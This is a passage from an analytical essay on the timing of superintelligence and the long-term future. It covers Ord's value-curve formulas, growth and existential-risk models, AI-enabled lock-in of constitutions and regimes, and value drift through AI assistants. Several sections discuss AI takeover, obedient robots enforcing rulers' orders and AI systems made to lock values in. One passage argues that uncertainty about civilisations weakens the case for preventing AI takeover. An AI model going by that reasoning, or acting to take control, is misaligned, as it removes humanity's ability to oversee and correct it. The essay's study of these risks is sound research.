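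A commenter on Dai's post argues that two versions of the same reflection could reach opposite conclusions just because people read the same books in a different order, since what people learn early affects how they understand everything they learn later. Stocker adds that some good things may be incompatible. Athens offered its citizens broad political participation, Sparta offered discipline and service, and no amount of reflection would produce a city with all the virtues of both.

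MacAskill replies that if extremely well-informed people still disagreed after all that time, he would be more inclined to doubt that there is a correct answer. They could then divide the universe and trade. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so ten billion people would get two each. The division would still go better after reflection, because each person would know more about what she wanted. So the case for waiting can hold even if people never come to agree, but it would no longer include the hope of one future that is best for everyone.

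### Whether waiting is itself a lasting choice

Stocker's deepest objection is that humanity might have to make the lasting choices before it could start reflecting on them. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Better reasoning might require people to change their own minds and bodies. People would want to think very carefully before taking either step.

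A system built to protect the reflection could also outlast its purpose. Hanson fears that people would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. AI makes this more plausible because it could make institutions extremely stable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* treats that stability as a danger if the institutions have bad values, but also as something liberal democracy may need for its long-term survival.

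MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments. For example, a treaty against settling other star systems could expire after fifty years unless most countries renewed it. No small group could then prolong the wait forever, although countries might spend the last few years before each deadline preparing to race for those systems. Waiting and settling the galaxy at once would both commit humanity to something, but a treaty is easier to cancel than settlement is to undo.

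### What the living are owed

A long delay to superintelligence would deprive many people now alive of their only chance of a much longer life. Stocker quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat living people as pillars "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". On the impartial view, the sacrifice can still be right.

This objection is strong against delaying superintelligence but weak against delaying the settlement of space. A seventy-year-old woman who receives the new medicine in 2040 loses very little if nobody leaves for another galaxy until 3040. But Stocker counts much longer lives among the changes that people would need to reflect on first. This concern has some merit, since rulers who never aged could hold power indefinitely. Even so, term limits would address that danger far more directly than delaying the treatment for a debate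 during which billions of people would die.

Delaying superintelligence itself is harder to justify. The narrower tools Ord describes could still improve medicine, and a commenter on Dai's post thinks supporters of a pause may need to promise something specific, such as continued funding to apply existing AI to curing cancer and raising incomes worldwide. Keeping such a promise would reduce what people lose by waiting, but many would still die before the new treatments arrived.

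## Whether moving progress forward adds value

Supporters of speed and supporters of waiting mostly agree that delay makes a good future less valuable. For people now alive, the loss is obvious. On the impartial long-term view, it is less clear that delay matters, apart from a few distant galaxies moving out of reach and the risk of catastrophe in the meantime. If civilisation will go through the same stages either way, reaching each one a year sooner might add nothing.

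### Four ways to change the curve

Ord works this out with his curve of humanity's value over time, whose area equals the average value of a year multiplied by the number of years. He considers four simple changes to the curve:

- An advancement moves it earlier.
- A *speed-up* compresses it, so that humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
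- A *gain* raises the value of every future year by the same amount. Saving a species might do this, if the species adds the same value each year it survives.
- An *enhancement* raises the value of every future year by the same proportion, as might happen if people adopted better values just before those values became permanent.

The table gives Ord's formulas for small changes, where v₀ is the value of the present year, vₑ the value of the final year, v̄ the average value per year, and τ the number of years left. The last column applies them to a civilisation that lasts a million years and whose yearly value soon rises to ten times its present level and stays there. The unit is the value of the present year, so this future is worth about ten million.

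| Change | Effect on total value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years, end date fixed | (vₑ − v₀) × d | one year: +9 |
| Advancement of d years, end also comes sooner | −v₀ × d | one year: −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor k, end date fixed | (vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/k) × τ | 1%: almost nothing |
| Speed-up by a factor k, end also comes sooner | −v̄ × (1 − 1/k) × τ | 1%: −99,000 |
| Gain of g in every year | g × τ | 1% of the present year's value: +10,000 |
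| Enhancement by a factor k | (k − 1) × v̄ × τ | 1%: +100,000 |
| Chance of survival multiplied by k | (k − 1) × v̄ × τ | from 80% to 81%: +125,000 |

An advancement is worth so little because its value does not grow with the length of the future. If this civilisation lasted a billion years, an advancement would still be worth 9, while an enhancement or a better chance of survival would be worth a thousand times more. In the million-year example, a one-year advancement does about as much good as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is much easier, since advancing everything by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

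These formulas also assume that the change would not have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the speed-up it caused would probably have come later without the first farmers. Improving values may also only bring forward a change that would have happened anyway, unless something locks the better values in. The same doubt doesn't apply to preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent.

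### When the end comes sooner too

Economic arguments for progress often treat the future as endless, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. Ord points out that humanity will eventually end, and that the value of an advancement depends on whether the end also comes sooner. Suppose only six years remain, worth 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 10, and any further years would also have been worth 10.

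| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 10 | 34 |
| One year sooner, end date fixed | 2, 4, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 43 |
| One year sooner, end also one year sooner | 2, 4, 7, 10, 10 | 33 |

If the end date is fixed, moving progress forward by a year lets humanity swap a year worth 1 for a year worth 10. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

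Moving progress forward would not make the sun burn out or an asteroid arrive any sooner. But if humanity ends through nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy, moving progress forward would probably bring that end forward too. Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives, but we cannot infer from this which kind of ending to expect.

Someone who is unsure can calculate how likely a fixed end date has to be. If its probability is p, an advancement of one year breaks even when

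p × (vₑ − v₀) = (1 − p) × v₀

which simplifies to p = v₀ ÷ vₑ. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough, because a 10% chance of gaining 9 balances a 90% chance of losing 1. If they are a million times as good, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, and it is especially strong for anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well.

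However, the formula uses the value of the final years, which may not be the best ones. A civilisation in slow decline around dying stars might get less value from a year than we do now, in which case a permanent advancement would be bad even with a fixed end date. It would be better to reach the peak early without also bringing the decline forward. Ord notes that Bostrom's 2003 estimate of what we lose by settling space late concerned this kind of temporary advancement.

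People who discount the future could favour an advancement even if it makes the end come a year sooner, because the lost year is so far away. Ord finds this troubling because it amounts to taking from the future to benefit the present. A person-affecting view can also favour the advancement, without discounting the future. People alive now would get better years sooner, and if the end is far enough away, none of them would live long enough to lose the final year.

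### Danger in every year and danger at every step

A single end date is a simplification, because humanity could end in any year. An advancement's effect on the chance of survival depends on where the danger comes from. Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, which builds up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *transition risk*, which comes from passing through a particular step.

Nuclear weapons have posed both one-time and ongoing risks. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* reports that some physicists worried the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. That danger ended with the test, but the arsenals that followed could lead to a catastrophic war in any year.

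A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Let h be the chance of catastrophe this year and W the value of everything after this year if humanity gets through it. The future is then worth v₀ + (1 − h) × W. If an advancement skips this year:

- Under state risk, humanity also skips the year's danger. The future is worth W, a change of h × W − v₀.
- Under transition risk, humanity still has to take the dangerous step, only sooner. The future is worth (1 − h) × W, a change of −v₀.

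If h is 0.1%, skipping a year of state risk is worthwhile whenever the future is worth more than a thousand years like this one. For the million-year civilisation in the first table, skipping a year of risk adds as much value as about 10,000 present years, compared with 9 from swapping a present year for a final one. So on the impartial view, the main reason to move progress forward is to get out of danger sooner, though this reason disappears under pure transition risk.

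AI could bring both kinds of risk. Switching on a superintelligence whose goals nobody can check is a transition risk. If its developers know no more about it in 2040 than in 2030, switching it on is equally dangerous at either date. Widespread powerful models would create a state risk, because every year brings another chance that someone will use one to design a pathogen or that an army will lose control of its weapons. This gives people a reason to move quickly from the first dangerous systems to whatever will make them safe.

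### Growing out of danger

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that we may be living through a "time of perils", in which humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model behind this idea. They begin with the case where the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. If X is the sum of the yearly danger over all future years, the chance of survival is e⁻ˣ.

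For example, if humanity spends 100 years at levels of technology that carry a risk of 0.2% a year, X is 0.2 and the chance of getting through them is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90%. The danger might peak sooner, which could make faster growth look reckless at the time, but the total risk would be lower.

Stopping would be the worst choice in this model, because the danger would never end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

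This first model gives no reason to think that advanced technology will ever be safe. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk is then

δ = c × Aᵅ × xᵝ

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, x is the share they actually consume, and c is a constant. They assume that α is positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it. They also assume that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety could reduce the danger.

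As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they eventually buy enough safety for the danger to fall. Danger therefore follows an upside-down U as wealth grows, which economists call a *Kuznets curve*. People who expect faster growth also become more careful beforehand, because the future they are protecting is worth more.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, technology grows by 2% a year, and the risk of catastrophe is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65%. Suddenly leaping ten years ahead would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk.

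That is a real benefit, but an error elsewhere could easily cancel it. The leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011. Reducing AI risk from Ord's estimate of 10% to 9% would have the same effect. If the leap also raised AI risk to 11%, that increase would cancel the benefit.

### When faster growth is more dangerous

The hopeful result requires each doubling of consumption to add less welfare than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, the planner never spends enough on safety and a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies suggesting that each doubling does add less.

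It is harder to know whether money can buy enough safety. A forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's work reports his objection that the 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, even though technology itself plausibly drives the worst risks. In the 2024 version, technology raises the danger directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection, but it does so only if β is larger than α. Economic growth would not protect us from a superintelligence if no amount of spending could control it.

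Rivalry between countries is another problem. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are. This is a good objection to assuming a single sensible planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they give an example in which faster technological progress does not make safety improve any faster.

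In that example, the yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. Suppose the danger starts at 1%. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the danger falls so fast that humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)¹·⁵, the danger still falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only 14% and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

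*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar problem. In a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction.

Transition risk can also make speed dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), a set of slides for a January 2025 talk, gives building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of such a risk. The effect of speed depends on how the yearly risk changes with it. Suppose a series of experiments would take 20 years at a risk of 1% a year, and researchers decide to work twice as fast.

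| Effect of doubling the speed | Years needed | Yearly risk | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original speed) | 20 | 1% | 82% |
| Yearly risk stays the same | 10 | 1% | 90% |
| Yearly risk doubles | 10 | 2% | 82% |
| Yearly risk quadruples | 10 | 4% | 67% |

If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, running experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but doesn't change the total risk. Jones assumes this in his models of AI risk. The yearly risk could quadruple if researchers no longer had time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, which seems a reasonable fear about a race to build superintelligence.

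Good policy can still make faster progress safer, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring a city's wastewater for new diseases helps protect it against accidents at every nearby laboratory. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates how much experiments can share precautions.

### The safest speed

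When both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed can lie somewhere between stopping and racing. A simple version, which is not from the paper, shows how. Suppose state risk is 0.1% a year at any speed, while transition risk is 0.4% a year at today's speed and grows with the square of speed. Moving s times as fast means taking 1/s as long, so the total risk for each year's worth of progress at today's speed is

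0.1% ÷ s + 0.4% × s

This risk is 0.5% at today's speed, 0.4% at half speed and 1.04% at a tenth of today's speed, so half speed is the safest. But if transition risk were only 0.025% a year at today's speed, going twice as fast would be safest.

In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, concludes from the paper that people should outrun danger and that slowing down is usually a mistake. But according to a passage quoted in the same post, the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation raises transition risk, so growing faster than that would be more dangerous. The result is a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever,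 but it does not show whether AI companies are now moving too slowly or too fast.

### Moving AI forward is not an advancement

Bringing superintelligence forward by a year would be an advancement in Ord's sense only if everything else also came a year sooner, including safety research, laws, treaties and moral understanding. An AI company that buys more computer chips does not bring all of these forward. If companies will be able to build superintelligence in 2035 and engineers will learn how to control it in 2040, more chips could bring the first date forward by a year without doing the same for the second.

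| Change | Superintelligence possible | Reliable control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years |
| Everything a year sooner | 2034 | 2039 | 5 years |
| Only AI capability a year sooner | 2034 | 2040 | 6 years |
| Only safety a year sooner | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |
| Only AI capability a year later | 2036 | 2040 | 4 years |

Moving everything forward leaves the gap unchanged. The other changes could alter civilisation's direction by affecting humanity's chance of survival or the values it ends up with. Ord's analysis of advancements answers the AI timing question only to the extent that the date has no such effect. If the date changes the chance of survival by even a hundredth of a percentage point, then in the million-year example that change matters about a hundred times as much as the benefit of reaching better years sooner.

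AI might eventually speed up nearly everything, including safety research. That would be closer to a true advancement, but some things would probably not keep up. An AI system might test a thousand designs in an afternoon, while a legislature would still need months to debate a law and voters would still wait years for an election.

Ord uses the term *differential progress* for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for this, noting that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Someone could therefore accept their whole case for growth and still want to slow the development of the most dangerous AI systems.

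If advancing everything would be bad but advancing safety or better institutions would be good, then advancing only the rest would be worse than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this could be a reason to delay technological, economic and scientific progress while encouraging moral and institutional progress. People who favour progress in general may not like that conclusion.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends faster science by treating it as a separate goal from reducing new dangers. It focuses mainly on biology. It gives a 25% chance that experts are right about the scale of the danger, a 50% chance that faster science could still affect when the danger begins, and a 50% chance that science could not bring us to safety sooner. Multiplying these gives a 6.25% chance that all three hold, in which case faster science would make extinction more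 likely.

6.25% may be too high to ignore when a long future is at stake. Separating the two goals makes sense for most science, since a better telescope or a faster way to review grants has little to do with engineered pathogens. Separating them is much harder for AI, because research that makes a system better at designing drugs may also make it better at designing weapons.

Claims about differential progress need their own evidence. Anyone who wants to fund safety research has to show that it makes AI safer faster than it helps companies build more powerful systems, and anyone who wants to delay AI has to show that safety research and institutions would keep improving during the delay. If the companies building AI also do most of the safety research and need their newest models for it, a pause could move both dates back by a year and leave the five-year gap unchanged.

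## Whether an early good future could still be improved

The case for a long reflection depends on the first good future being hard to change. Suppose humanity becomes rich and peaceful in 2035, but its economy runs on digital minds that suffer. If people notice and outlaw this in 2100, the suffering will have lasted 65 years. In a civilisation that lasts a million years, that is less than 0.01% of its history, so on the impartial long-term view, avoiding it would hardly have justified waiting. But if nobody can ever outlaw it, the suffering lasts for the full million years, and even a long delay to prevent it could have been worthwhile.

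### How AI could make arrangements last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, would affect the stability of societies. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing. For example, its economy might swing between boom and bust forever while digital minds never get any rights.

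Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes several ways AI could bring this about, including a constitution that AI enforces. The world's dominant country or alliance would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and would build police and military robots that obey the constitution and defer to this AI in disputes. Engineers would keep copies of the AI in many places and could start up an original copy to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

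Copying protects very well against accidents. If each of ten copies had an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, and someone replaced any failed copies each year, all ten would fail in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years. But every copy would share any flaw in the original. Two rival countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent if each could verify that the other's AI systems would obey it.

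Death has limited how long any ruler can stay in power, and AI could remove that limit. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler might not need copies of himself, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that a regime can hardly guarantee that its human supporters will stay loyal forever, but could guarantee this much more easily with AI. For example, robots built to obey would fire on a crowd when ordered to, which soldiers have sometimes refused to do.

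Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and whoever makes them will choose their preferences. A tyrant could design a population that loves the regime and would never rebel, but a democracy might do something similar with good intentions, by giving every new mind the moral views of the day. If moral progress depends partly on new generations questioning what their parents believed, this could slow or stop it. People may also learn to edit their own beliefs, and a religious or political movement could press its members to make their faith unshakeable.

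Early claims on space could fix the distribution of power even if values kept changing. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. It would then matter a great deal whether people divided them by auction, negotiation or first come, first served.

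A smaller version of this problem could come much sooner. On a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back. A lead in rockets would be a big advantage, but rivals could have decades to catch up before anyone settled another star system.

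### From possible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it would be feasible for AI institutions to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. This would require engineers to give an AI precise goals and check that it keeps them, which nobody can yet do reliably. The same skill would make the AI transition safer. So if humanity survives because engineers have learned to control AI, it will also have the means to make a bad constitution permanent.

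MacAskill goes further and argues that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have permanent effects. When he wrote the essay, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. He expects rapid progress to turn a small lead in AI into overwhelming power for one country or alliance. Dangerous new weapons would give its leaders a reason to tighten their control, at least for a while, and longer lives would give them a selfish reason to keep it. Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs, sometimes successfully. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

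Temporary control could become permanent through what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. But longer terms alone would not make its control permanent. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in every term, it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, or just over 10,000 years, and a 6% chance of lasting the 27 terms needed to reach a billion years. If the chance of losing power instead started at 10% and halved each term, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

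Overall, MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control. For example, if the century began with even odds between a wonderful future and a worthless one, a fall of a third would mean ending it with odds of about 79 to 21 in favour of one of them. That would be a very large change for one century, but it would still leave much undecided.

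Holden Karnofsky also supports the idea but is unsure about it. His blog series argues that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Why arrangements might still change

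Past empires, religions and moral codes have all changed, including many whose founders meant them to last forever. MacAskill argues that this doesn't show change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, new generations have different values, inventions upset the balance of power and rivals invade, and AI could remove each of these causes.

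Given this reply, history cannot rule out lock-in, but a regime would probably have to remove nearly all of these causes. If it had an independent 80% chance of removing each of the four, its chance of removing them all would be only 41%. The chance could be higher, because a superintelligence able to prevent rebellions could probably also foresee dangerous inventions and deter invaders.

Competition could also keep the future open to change. If dozens of countries and companies had advanced AI, none could impose its constitution on the others, and each could copy whatever worked elsewhere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson complained that the book uses "value lock-in" for different things. Values might stop changing because a ruler enforces them, or because they have outcompeted all the alternatives. Dividing power among many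 groups would prevent one ruler from enforcing values on everyone, but everyone might still end up with the values that spread fastest, and those could be terrible.

Early choices can become hard to reverse for more ordinary reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that technologies often become entrenched because of sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate, rather than because they are better. Values can also be hard to change. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should learn, cites evidence that values and institutions reinforce each other, and that some differences in values date from events whose institutional causes vanished long ago.

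This evidence suggests that an early good future would improve slowly, but the evidence covers decades and centuries. A bad law that takes 300 years to repeal would hardly affect the total value of a million-year future, though it would matter enormously to the people living under it.

People who think the effects of our present choices will fade over time often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation in time. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates leave only about a 25% chance that nobody ever lives there. Preventing extinction would therefore mainly affect who lives there, and its value would depend on whether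 humans would do better than their replacements.

The same point applies to an AI that takes control, because it would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks we cannot predict which civilisations will be better therefore has little long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. This is a good reply to people who make an exception for takeover as well as extinction, but it doesn't refute someone willing to give up both exceptions.

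### Evidence from the use of AI today

Personal AI assistants might slow moral change without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has an assistant that learns its user's values. Because it learns from her past, the assistant pulls the user towards values she used to hold, while experience pulls her towards values that suit present conditions. In the simplest version, which has one user and steadily changing conditions, her values trail behind by

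(1 ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

steps of change, where w is how quickly she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences her, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her values.

At the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), her values eventually stay 40 steps behind the conditions around her, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence and 24 if it updated five times as fast. But if the assistant never updated, her values would move at a third of the speed of those conditions, and the gap would keep growing.

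Sudden changes are harder to deal with. In one simulation of an extreme shock, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential assistants remained badly adapted. The second group kept using their assistants because user and assistant still agreed. In the model, the best values are those that suit present conditions, but in a society that was becoming crueller, strongly influential assistants would slow the decline.

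Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a feedback loop in which an AI learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users mistake this for independent evidence. In their mathematical model, everyone eventually becomes confident of something false if

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Here a trust of 1 means considering another's opinion as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, a trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough. But the result assumes that nobody realises where the AI's opinions come from. It also leaves out fact-checking and people's tendency to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group.

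The paper's real-world evidence comes from people's conversations with GPT models. The range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly when new versions were released and stayed lower, although in some cases it grew over time. This is worrying, but people may simply have started using the newer models for different tasks. AI can also help people change their minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

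### Whether people would aim at the good

Even if the future stays open, people may not improve it much. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a surviving civilisation would reach a near-best future, assuming that few possible futures come close to the best. It could do so if most people came to agree on what is good and cared enough to act on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely.

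People now agree about health and wealth because both help with almost any goal, but that agreement may not last. The essay compares them to travellers who set out from the same spot in different directions. The travellers are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people will eventually agree. Much of it happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens cannot do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

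Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and offer better moral arguments, but people might not want to follow their advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people ignore them even after learning them. If there are none, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

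Great wealth might make people more generous, because they would run out of things to buy for themselves. So far it has had little such effect. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn them $800 billion a year, but they give away about $50 billion a year.

Patience might do more to spread concern for others, because people who care about the distant future have a reason to save. If they began with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 5% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of the total after about 240 years. That would not help if someone had already made the important decisions in the first ten years.

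### Trade between people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable society in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy minds. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have the other galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about digital minds could also pay others to treat those minds well. Groups might even use the same resources to meet different goals, for example by creating minds that are both blissful and wise.

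These deals are easy when one side's wishes take few resources to satisfy. They are much harder when several groups each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, because every galaxy one group gets is a loss to the others. Each group's share would then depend mainly on how much it owned before trading began.

Concentrated power would make good trades less likely. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the best moral view after careful thought. If ten people chosen at random controlled the world, there would be a 1% chance that the group included such a person. With ten thousand people in control, it would be nearly certain. Actual dictators would probably be worse than a random choice, since ruthless people are more likely to seize power.

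Threats could spoil even a world that is open to trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to torture animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Suppose people spend 95% of the universe's resources on good things and 5% on carrying out threats, and the suffering this causes counts ten times as heavily as the same amount of good. The result is worth 95 − 50 = 45% of the maximum. If 10% went to carrying out threats, the result would be worth less than nothing. A legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be extremely valuable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

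A bargain may also be easier to reach early. Most people today would be satisfied with wealth and security, so they might readily agree to let others use distant galaxies. Once they were rich, their remaining wishes might take far more resources to satisfy. This is a reason to agree on some rules early, even if people leave most questions open.

### A case with numbers

Suppose the first good future is worth 10% of the best if it never changes, and there is a chance q that people later raise its value to 80%. If we ignore the time this takes, its expected value is

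10% + q × 70%

Suppose waiting would give humanity a 30% chance of reaching the 80% future straight away, and a 70% chance of getting the same first good future, with the same chance of improving it later. The table shows how much waiting adds, before counting the risk of catastrophe during the wait, and the longest wait that would be worth that risk.

| Chance of later improvement | Value without waiting | Value after waiting | Gain from waiting | Longest worthwhile wait at 0.1% hazard | Longest worthwhile wait at 1% hazard |
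|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 31% | 21 points | 1,130 years | 113 years |
| 20% | 24% | 40.8% | 16.8 points | 530 years | 53 years |
| 70% | 59% | 65.3% | 6.3 points | 101 years | 10 years |

A 70% chance of later improvement reduces the gain from waiting by 70%. It reduces the longest worthwhile wait by even more, about 91%, because a catastrophe during the wait would now destroy a much more valuable future. At the lower hazard, a wait of centuries is no longer worthwhile, but a ten-year wait still is, because it would gain 6.3 points and lose about 0.65 to the hazard.

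A future that can improve can also get worse. Suppose the first good future would be worth 10% if it never changed. With a 20% chance of rising to 80% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, it would be worth 22%. But if the fall might be to −80% instead, because someone filled the galaxies with suffering, it would be worth only 6%. It could therefore make sense to lock in a few protections against the worst outcomes, such as a ban on torture, and leave almost everything else open.

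The 10% in this example differs from MacAskill's current estimate that surviving futures are worth 5–10% of the best, because his figure is an average that already includes the chance of later improvement. If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best on average and none is worse than nothing, at most one in eight can reach 80%. Someone who accepts his estimate therefore can't also assume a 70% chance of later improvement, unless the improvement is much smaller.

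### What could change the estimate

AI engineering will provide some evidence about whether an early good future could still be improved. If researchers could show that an AI keeps the same goals through years of further training, permanent constitutions would become more realistic. If goals kept drifting despite researchers' best efforts, it would be harder for rulers to lock anything in, but also harder for humanity to keep AI safe.

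Political evidence may be easier to gather. Later improvement is more likely if several countries and companies have the most capable AI, military systems obey the law rather than one leader, and treaties on AI and space have expiry dates or workable rules for changing them. Improvement would be less likely if a government used AI to cancel elections and then became steadily harder to remove.

Researchers could also study the people who would have to make the improvements. They could compare how often users of AI assistants and other people change their moral views over ten years. They could give people from different cultures the same arguments and plenty of time to discuss them with AI advisers, and see whether their views move closer together. If their views did, and people then gave up something they valued because of what they had learned, later improvement would look more likely. But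 people in such a study would have little power to lose, so the results would be much weaker evidence of what a dictator or the owner of a thousand galaxies would do.

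## Whether delay makes the later future better

Even if an early good future would be hard to improve once it arrived, that favours delay only if people would use the extra years to make the later future better. Engineers could learn to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend, which would raise S, the chance of getting through the AI transition safely. Governments could agree on laws, inspections and treaties, which would affect both S and F, the value of the future that follows. People could also better understand what is valuable, which would mainly raise F.

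These things need not improve together. During a ten-year delay, engineers might solve most of the technical problems while rival governments put the research under military secrecy and come to care only about winning. If S rose from 80% to 90% but F fell from 10% of the best to 8.5%, the expected value of the future would fall from 8% to 7.65%, even before counting the background hazard, so the delay would have been a mistake even though it made the AI safer.

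### When another year stops being worth it

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, deals only with survival. Humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. If h is the yearly background hazard and r(t) is the chance that a launch after t years ends in catastrophe, the chance of surviving both is

P(t) = e^(−h × t) × (1 − r(t))

The first factor shrinks by a proportion h each year. Waiting therefore raises P as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − r, grows by a larger proportion than that. The best moment to launch comes when the two rates are equal. If r falls at a steady rate λ, this happens when

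r = h ÷ (λ + h)

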